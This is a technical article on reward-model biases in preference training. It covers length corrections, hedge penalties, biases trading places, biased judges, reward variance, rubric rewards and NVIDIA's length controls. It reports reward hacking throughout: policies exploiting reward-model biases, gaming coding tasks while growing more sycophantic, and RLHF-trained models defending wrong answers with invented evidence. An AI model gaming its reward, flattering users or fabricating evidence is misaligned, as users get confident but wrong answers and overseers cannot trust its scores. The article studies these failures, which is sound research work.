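| −0.002 (penalty twice the size of the bias) | −116 tokens | −1.6 |

Once the length bias is removed, nothing offsets the penalty on hedges, so the average answer loses 0.8 of its three hedges. It also becomes slightly shorter than at the start, because answers with fewer hedges tend to be shorter. An excessive length penalty doubles the loss of hedges. The third row is closer to the GRPO runs with λ = 8, in which length also fell below its starting point.

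The correction leaves the reward's penalty for each hedge unchanged at 0.04 points. The effect also depends on the covariance between length and hedging. If the two were uncorrelated, training would remove 0.8 hedges with or without the correction.

### Why a fixed set of answers can hide the problem

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. In the example, such a test would correctly show that the score no longer depends on length and that the penalty per hedge is unchanged, but it would not show that the trained policy now drops hedges it used to keep. Developers can detect that only by using the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, and then examining the resulting answers.

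Lamparth and colleagues prove that better scores on the fixed set cannot solve this in general. They compare the policy trained on the corrected reward with the one trained on the original, and distinguish four main outcomes:

- Success: true quality rises and no other spurious feature changes.
- Success with a side effect: true quality rises, but another spurious feature also changes.
- Substitution: another spurious feature changes, and true quality falls or stays the same.
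- Overcorrection: true quality falls, and no other spurious feature changes.

Here, a feature is spurious if it gives no further information about true quality once the prompt and the other listed features are known.

The theorem states that, for any β, there is a combination of reward model, correction and test set for which four different reference policies lead to the four outcomes. Every score computed on the test set is the same for all four policies, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

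The proof uses three normally distributed features, which can be called length, confidence and accuracy. The original reward is their sum, true quality is accuracy alone, and the correction removes length from the reward. In the test set the three features are uncorrelated, but in the reference policies length is correlated with the others. This table sets β to 1 and measures changes in standard deviations:

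| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the substitution row, training on the corrected reward raises confidence by 1.0, less than the 1.5 from training on the original reward. The definition of substitution counts any change in an untargeted feature, whether that bias grows or shrinks, so it includes some cases that few people would call substitution. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If length and confidence instead have a correlation of −0.5, the correction raises confidence by 0.5 and accuracy still falls.

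This proves that such cases exist but does not estimate how common they are. The proof also relies on the test answers being distributed differently from the reference policy's. If the test answers come from the reference policy and β is known, testers can weight each answer by e^(r/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. The estimate becomes unreliable under strong optimisation, when the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy almost never produces.

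A companion theorem shows that testers can always tell the four outcomes apart if they have answers from both trained policies, know the true quality of those answers, and have a list of the spurious features. The theorem requires bounded rewards and features, no redundant features, and enough variety among answers for each feature to change while the others stay the same.

The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by exactly the quantities that the testers are assumed to measure. In practice, true quality is what a reward model is meant to estimate, and no list of features is complete. A test that finds no substitution can therefore rule it out only among the measured features.

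A correction can also shrink the spread of the scores, which acts like a larger β but leaves ranking tests unchanged. Quality might then improve just because optimisation was weaker. Lamparth and colleagues recommend four checks:

1. Use the corrected reward in best-of-N or a short training run, and measure quality on the resulting answers.
2. Measure at least length, confidence and sycophancy in those answers, whichever of them the correction targets.
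3. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.
4. Repeat the test with at least two reference policies from different model families.

### Re-testing published corrections

Best-of-64 tests of two published length corrections give a first idea of how often fixed-set results are misleading. One correction, Huang and colleagues' fitted curve, nearly eliminated the correlation between score and length across all prompts. The table shows its effect among answers to the same general instruction, and how often a judge preferred the answer chosen with the correction to the one chosen without it, after controlling for length.

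| Reward model | Length correlation before | Length correlation after | Win rate of corrected choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | 48.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | 51.2% |

The correction significantly lowered quality for two reward models and raised it for two, although the differences are small. The length correlation that remained after the correction does not predict whether quality rose or fell. For example, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B ended with by far the strongest bias against length, yet its choices improved the most.

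The other correction was the projection that Fein and colleagues developed. It reduced AllenAI-Llama-8B's length correlation almost to zero but made the model's choices worse.

These tests do not demonstrate substitution, because nobody measured confidence, sycophancy or other features in the chosen answers. The losses could equally come from overcorrection. Lamparth and colleagues suggest finding the cause of an overcorrection by applying the correction at several partial strengths. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something that readers value. They did not run this check on the fitted curve, which they used at a single, untuned strength.

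They also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and sorted them by the evidence reported:

| Evidence | Works |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rose, but too few other features were measured to rule out substitution | 12 |
| The correction's effect on the trained policy's quality was not measured or not isolated | 13 |

Based on the new tests, the first group includes the methods of Huang's and Fein's teams. It also includes the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO. That penalty worked well on dialogue, but in one setting on Reddit summaries it lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues did not consider this drop statistically significant. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was significant, though each setting had only one training run.

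None of the 30 works measured confidence in the trained policy's answers, which is a gap given how strongly reward models penalise hedges. This gap is not evidence that the 12 apparent successes replaced one bias with another without anyone noticing, and few studies in any field could meet a standard that requires knowing true quality. FiMi-RM and Kim and colleagues' rewritten pairs are among the 12, and both may have worked as intended.

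### Other evidence that biases trade places

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) provides independent support. Its method lists the ways a policy exploits a reward model during training, with example answers for each. The researchers paired these examples with better answers and retrained the reward model on the pairs. A policy trained on the new reward model still hacked it. Scores on a separate benchmark, MindEval, rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The exploits were mostly different from those in the first run.

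This is consistent with substitution over repeated rounds of correction. But the experiment neither penalized a single feature nor measured stated confidence, so it does not replicate the length-penalty result. The policy might also have found some of the new exploits without the retraining, because two training runs on the same reward model can find different ones.

Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model in the length-penalty runs, has other biases that training could exploit instead of length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit that tested 17 features by adding them one at a time to answers without changing the length. The reward model favoured 10 features that a strong language-model judge disfavoured, including invented supporting details, a made-up quotation from a named official, and triple spaces between words.

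Which bias a policy exploits depends partly on what it can easily write. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used language-model judges with deliberately added biases as the reward. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit every bias except, on one dataset, a preference for a strict format. When asked directly to satisfy each bias, it succeeded in 100% of trials for favoured words, 99% for tone and 95% for self-praise, but only 66% for format. Training pressure can therefore shift more easily to a confident tone than to a habit the model can barely produce.

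Biases can also grow together. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to game coding tasks and found that it also became more sycophantic, even though sycophancy was not directly rewarded. Similarly, a policy that learned to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy also showed more of the other. When biases are linked like this, correcting one might reduce both.

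Sycophantic answers can also be shorter. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not, after accounting for the model and the post, perhaps because criticism takes more explaining than approval.

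A penalty on length could therefore encourage flattery in answers to personal questions, even if verbosity and flattery go together elsewhere. The Reddit result is only a correlation, and it disappeared when the researchers used a separate measure of sycophancy, in which the models gave a one-word verdict on the author. Developers cannot assume that correcting for length will shift flattery in the same direction on every kind of prompt.

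### Judges that share the bias

Testing the trained policy's own answers helps only if the judge can recognise bad answers. Most studies use a language model as the judge, and these judges share many of reward models' biases, including a preference for longer answers.

If a length correction makes a policy drop its hedges while accuracy stays the same, a judge biased against hedges will score the new answers higher. Researchers would then report a success, although users would have less warning of mistakes. A second judge with the same bias would also score the new answers higher, which would make the result look more reliable than it is.

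Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) that measured how far a weak judge can be misled. The judge, a language model, checked each answer against a list of criteria, and GRPO trained the policy to meet more of them. At first, a panel of stronger judges rejected 39% of the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. Later in training, the panel rejected 65%.

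Other judges, who did not see the list of criteria, then compared the trained model with the original. They rated the trained model higher only for completeness, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and lower for factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. About 90% of the weight in the criteria had gone to things an answer should include, so adding material was an effective way to raise the score. The comparison comes from a single training run.

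Human evaluators can also share the reward model's biases, since its training labels come from people. In a study by Wen and colleagues (2025), also cited in the survey, RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence. Evaluators working under time pressure approved more answers, although correctness barely changed. Checking answers against known solutions avoids much of this problem, which is a strength of the trivia test in the length-penalty experiment.

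### What length-controlled evaluation adjusts for

AlpacaEval and the Chatbot Arena leaderboard both offer rankings that try to remove the effect of length from the judges' preferences. They do so by regression. In a simplified form, the model is

log-odds of winning = a + b · (difference in length),

where a is the advantage of one chat model over another and b is the effect of each extra token. After estimating both from many comparisons, the leaderboard sets the difference in length to zero and reports σ(a).

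Suppose a chat model wins 60% of comparisons, which is log-odds of about 0.4, with answers that are 200 tokens longer than its opponent's. If each extra token adds 0.003 to the log-odds, length contributes 200 × 0.003 = 0.6, which leaves −0.2 without the effect of length. The length-controlled win rate is then 45%, so the model would probably lose if its answers were the same length as its opponent's.

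AlpacaEval applies this idea to a language model's judgments, and Chatbot Arena applies it to human votes. The Arena's style control also adjusts for formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. Controlling for length changes the models' ranking considerably.

These scores use answers that the trained policies wrote, so they avoid the limits of a fixed test set. But the regression, like a length correction to a reward model, also removes credit for any useful information that helped the longer answers win.

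Length-controlled win rates also don't fully remove the effect of length. In an experiment by Yuan and colleagues (2025), a model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the requested answer length changed. A correction that shortens answers might therefore raise or lower this win rate by a few points just by changing their length. Several of the differences in the best-of-64 tests were smaller than that.

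The larger gap is the features that the regression omits. Suppose two policies write equally accurate answers of equal length, but one has stopped hedging, and the judge's bias against hedges raises that policy's log-odds of winning by 0.3. The regression has no term for hedges, so the 0.3 becomes part of a. The policy that stopped hedging gets a length-controlled win rate of 57% and appears to be the better model.

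Adding a term for hedges would remove this advantage, but someone would first have to think of it, and hedges that correctly warn of a mistake deserve credit. Counting the hedges in both policies' answers, separately for right and wrong answers, is simpler. This requires questions with known answers but no judgment of style.

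## Choosing a reward model

The choice of reward alone can double the length of a policy's answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares two rewards for training Qwen3-8B with GRPO, the ordinary score and a version rescaled within each group to discourage needless length. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, the starting model's answers averaged 1,171 tokens. Training with the ordinary reward raised the average to 2,343 tokens, while the rescaled reward raised it only to 1,178. The rescaled reward also raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.2 to 92.8, a gain comparable to or larger than the gain from the ordinary reward.

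Developers can compare reward models by checking how often each one picks the best of several fixed answers. This takes less compute than training a policy with every candidate, but it poorly predicts the policy that training will produce.

### Benchmark rank and the trained policy

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the same 13-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 2, with each of four reward models. The reward models had 13 or 70 billion parameters and were trained on either UltraFeedback, a synthetic set of about 61,000 preference pairs, or a mix of six datasets. The best-of-16 column averages only the tasks with long answers, while the PPO average covers 11 benchmarks, so the two are not comparable.

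| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | Average after PPO | School mathematics after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 | 53.0% |
| 13B, mix | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 | 51.0% |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| 70B, mix | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 51.5% |

The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest of the four policies. All four improved on the starting average of 56.8, and the best and worst differ by only 1.2 points. A lead of almost 19 points on RewardBench therefore did no real harm, but it brought no benefit either. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlate negatively with the results of RLHF.

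### Matching the reward model to the policy

Part of the explanation is the network the reward model starts from. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 sampling results. The team then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO. Before PPO, this policy, Tülu 3 8B with supervised fine-tuning only, averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

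| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |

The first and fourth rows are the cleanest comparison because those reward models were trained on the same data, with the same learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama-based reward model scored higher on the benchmark and chose better answers in best-of-16, but PPO with it barely improved the policy. The gap between matched and mismatched reward models remained when the team weakened the KL penalty.

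Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both start from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in their later training, so choosing a reward model of the same family and size is not enough. The prompts also matter. PPO used prompts from the Tülu preference data, and the reward model trained only on Skywork did worse.

Nine reward models that matched the policy in both respects scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark was more useful for identifying bad reward models. A policy trained with a reward model that scored 6.1 on the benchmark reached only 38.0.

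Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank answers from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do. A constant preference could not help a matched policy, because every answer in PPO comes from the policy and the same bonus on every answer would cancel out. A mismatched reward model might harm the policy by rewarding it for sounding more like Llama, but the experiments did not test this. They measured skills, so they also don't show whether a mismatch makes answers longer or more confident.

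### Rewards for a model's writing style

Fein and colleagues measured how strongly five reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. They took 4,800 answers, written by 24 models to real users' prompts, and calculated how probable each answer was under each of ten other models. To separate a model's style from text that is probable under every model, they subtracted the median probability under the other nine, then correlated the difference with the reward. The table shows four of the ten styles, and the last column gives the average strength of all ten correlations.

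| Reward model | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 | −0.23 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.37 | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.24 | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 | 0.09 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.27 | +0.11 | +0.01 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.25 | +0.19 | −0.21 | +0.05 | 0.11 |

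The square of a correlation roughly measures how much of the variation in reward ranks is associated with a style. The average is about 1%, but the largest correlation in the table gives 14%.

All five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5 7B most, so a reward model's own base is not the main influence on which style it favours. Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, starts from Qwen3-8B, but its scores have a correlation of only 0.06 with that model's style. The preference for Qwen2.5 7B's style may be partly justified, because the study did not hold quality fixed, and text that a fairly strong model assigns high probability to may simply be better. The scores of all five reward models correlated negatively with the style of the much weaker Qwen2.5 0.5B.

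### Accurate scores that barely vary

A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still improve a policy slowly. Suppose half of a policy's answers are right before training, and the reward model scores right answers 0.01 points higher than wrong ones. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the policy that maximises the objective gives right answers only 52.5% of the time. With a one-point gap, it would give right answers more than 99.99% of the time.

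Multiplying the scores by 100 would fix this example, but rescaling does not always help. A reward model may separate gibberish from prose by many points while giving nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write. The important quantity is the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the training time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the average variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this lower bound rises tenfold.

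To test the theory, they treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained a small policy, Pythia-2.8B, using several substitute rewards. One substitute kept every ranking from the true reward but narrowed the gaps between scores. They put all the rewards on the same overall scale.

| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
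|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's own answers | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from other models' answers | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The flattened reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, policies trained on learned rewards stopped improving sooner than those trained on the true reward, and sometimes got worse.

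After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, and −0.40 with accuracy alone. The negative correlation is partly due to the deliberately flattened reward, so it does not mean that accuracy generally hurts.

Best-of-N only needs the reward model to rank answers correctly, so an accurate reward model works well there even if its scores vary little. This could help explain why Malik and colleagues found that their benchmark predicted best-of-16 results better than it predicted PPO results, although they did not measure reward variance in those runs.

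High variance does not guarantee that a reward model will train a policy well, because score differences due to length or tone add to the variance as much as those due to quality. Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models, and the least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own score the most, but this did not translate into a higher true reward. Which of the four worked best depended on the policy. One part of RewardBench 2 tests for unwanted variation with questions that have several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if the score gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the right ones.

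### A single score, an ensemble or a judge

A single learned score takes little compute, but it mixes the rewards for accuracy, length and tone. Developers must find a bias in the score before they can correct for it.

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Averaging the scores reduces errors that differ between models but does not remove a bias they share. Razin and colleagues suggest that it also makes very low reward variance less likely. Among the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested, DeBERTa's preference for padding would partly offset the newer models' penalty on it, and its preference for Llama 2's style would offset Skywork-Llama-8B's bias against that style. But all five, on average, preferred wrong answers without a hedge, so averaging their scores would still penalise expressions of doubt. Adding more models trained on similar data may not correct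 this, and their agreement could be mistaken for evidence that the penalty is justified.

A language-model judge, or generative reward model, can reason about an answer before giving a verdict. On the mathematics part of RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.6% for Skywork-Llama-8B. On factual accuracy, Skywork-Llama-8B did better, scoring 84.6% to Gemini's 75.5%. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge can work out the answer. That limits its value against overconfidence, where the judge needs factual knowledge to tell whether a confident claim is true.

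According to Malik and colleagues, judges also tend to give several answers the same rating, which can leave GRPO with no training signal. Asking the judge to compare answers in pairs produces finer distinctions, but eight answers require 28 comparisons. A developer can tell the judge to ignore length or penalize unsupported certainty, but its biases may persist, such as the bias toward flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured.

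### A rubric with fitted weights

A rubric splits the reward into named criteria, which makes some biases visible before training. In September 2026, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built one from the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. The method has four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.7 turns the document into 329 criteria, including one for overstating certainty. The experiments use 89 of them.
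2. A language model scores each answer on every criterion.
3. The same model, guided by the constitution, ranks the answers.
4. A statistical fit finds the weights with which the scores best predict the rankings. The reward is then the weighted sum of an answer's scores.

The grader needs more than one answer to judge some criteria. To detect sycophancy, for example, it compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and checks whether the substance differs.

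The team did this separately with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The fitted weight on sycophancy was negative for GPT-OSS, near zero for Qwen and positive for Gemma, which means Gemma's rankings favoured sycophancy even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. An ordinary reward model trained on the same rankings could have learned this preference without anyone noticing.

The researchers then replaced the fitted weight with penalties of increasing strength. They asked each trained model to rate the same text from 1 to 5 twice, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. Stronger penalties greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings, including on a type of text that was not in the training data. Some difference remained, partly because the grader sometimes gives the more sycophantic of two answers the lower sycophancy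 score.

They also fixed the sign of each weight and refitted only its size to the data, so that a desirable behaviour could never lower the reward and an undesirable one could never raise it. This rules out Gemma's reward for sycophancy but does not guarantee a penalty, since a weight can still be zero. The other experiments gave qualitatively similar results with these weights.

Another experiment tested whether the rubric keeps out biases it does not list. The team flipped some preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models passed much of this bias on to the policy, while rubric rewards passed on little, with or without fixed signs. The rubric can record that an answer treats men and women differently, but not which group benefits, so fitting it to these labels could not directly reward stereotypes.

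By the same logic, a reward with no criterion for length could avoid favoring long answers. But length can still affect the reward through criteria such as completeness, as it did when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with reinforcement learning. Gaebler and colleagues only fine-tuned on the best answers from a fixed pool, so their policies had little opportunity to exploit the grader.

### What developers report

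NVIDIA describes the length controls for its open Nemotron models in unusual detail. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used a generative reward model that scored only the final answers, but responses quickly grew longer, mostly in the reasoning before the answer. The reward model did not receive that reasoning as input, so it cannot have directly rewarded its length. NVIDIA does not consider this reward hacking, because the language model was using more computation to get better scores.

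To limit growth in response length, the developers added a bonus for responses shorter than others to the same prompt, with separate weights for the reasoning and the answer. If this bonus is +0.1 for the shortest response and −0.1 for the longest, the difference is 0.2 points whether the lengths run from 100 to 200 tokens or from 2,000 to 4,000. A fixed penalty of 0.002 points per token would lower the longest response's score relative to the shortest's by 0.2 points in the first case and 4 points in the second, which could discourage necessary work on hard problems. A further bonus for conciseness goes only to high-quality responses, so the policy cannot get it with short, poor ones. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same two controls, with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that compares every pair of responses.

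*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (November 2026) reports that reasoning and answers still became considerably more verbose during reinforcement learning. The developers strengthened the length penalties on prompts scored by the generative reward model. On other prompts, they stopped excluding responses that exceeded the length limit, so these responses counted against the policy. Alternately tightening and loosening these controls improved accuracy while keeping verbosity down.

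Other length controls apply only to failures. In one run in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), a response that scores no better than its group's average starts to lose reward beyond 32,768 tokens, up to a maximum of 0.25. This works against GRPO's tendency to penalise long wrong answers less per token, without penalising long successful answers. A small general length term was added only late in the run.

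RLHF made the models in NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) less verbose and repetitive but worse at following strict instructions. The developers attribute the decline partly to the reward model, which encouraged qualities that people like but that can conflict with exact constraints. A program can check such constraints, and NVIDIA's newer recipes combine checkable tasks with judged ones. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) found that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than training in stages.

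All these controls act on length and don't change how much a confident tone is rewarded. Developers' published specifications do address tone. Anthropic's constitution, for example, addresses overstated certainty. But Gaebler and colleagues point out that even detailed instructions don't settle how much reward each behaviour should get.

### The case for data, starting model and algorithm

Ivison and colleagues conclude that the reward model matters less than the preference data and the choice of algorithm. When they trained Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. PPO beat DPO by 0.7 points on average, and the best of the three larger or more broadly trained reward models improved on the basic one by 0.6 points.

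The starting model also made a large difference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model averaged 61.3 after supervised fine-tuning alone, more than Tülu 2 13B did after DPO on the best dataset. PPO then raised its average to 65.8. When the developers mixed extra mathematics and coding prompts into that PPO run, the average was 58.9, although the same change lowered the Tülu 2 policies' average by less than a point.

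These results are good evidence that replacing one decent reward model with another rarely changes average skill by much. Malik and colleagues' results with matched reward models also support this. But preference data determine the reward in both PPO and DPO, so comparing datasets also means comparing rewards. The two datasets of Chatbot Arena votes gave the lowest averages. With the more recent one, the policy's safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, probably because the voters favoured more toxic answers.

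Average skill can also hide large changes in style, such as the doubling in length of Qwen3-8B's answers.

### What a developer has to decide

A developer can download a reward model or train one. Downloading saves the cost of labels and training, but a mismatch between the downloaded model and the policy can cancel most of the benefit of PPO. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the training recipe of a leading reward model to one's own model. For best-of-N sampling, the downloaded model may be the better choice.

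One way to compare candidate reward models is to have each one rank a fixed set of answers, which takes minutes. A short training run with each takes longer, but it can also reveal a mismatch or a bias that appears only in the trained policy.

Judges and rubrics need far more computation than a reward model that gives a single score. With 89 criteria, grading one answer requires 89 scores, and some of them require extra answers for comparison. But the developer can see what earns reward and change one criterion's weight without collecting new labels. This is most useful for behaviours that people label badly, such as expressing doubt.

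Length controls reduce computation and reading time, but a strong one can remove useful explanation and, as in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment, lower accuracy. Setting the control relative to the prompt and giving bonuses only to good answers reduces this risk, if the judge can identify them. To address confidence bias, the developer must decide which answers to check for correctness. Rewarding hedges on every answer would teach the policy to hedge everything, while rewarding them only on wrong answers requires known solutions or reliable fact-checking.

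Finally, developers have to decide when to stop training. Ivison and colleagues found that longer PPO training kept improving chat results on AlpacaEval, while scores for mathematics and for following exact instructions fell. A developer who picks the final version by its chat score would train for longer and get a model that is worse at the other two tasks.
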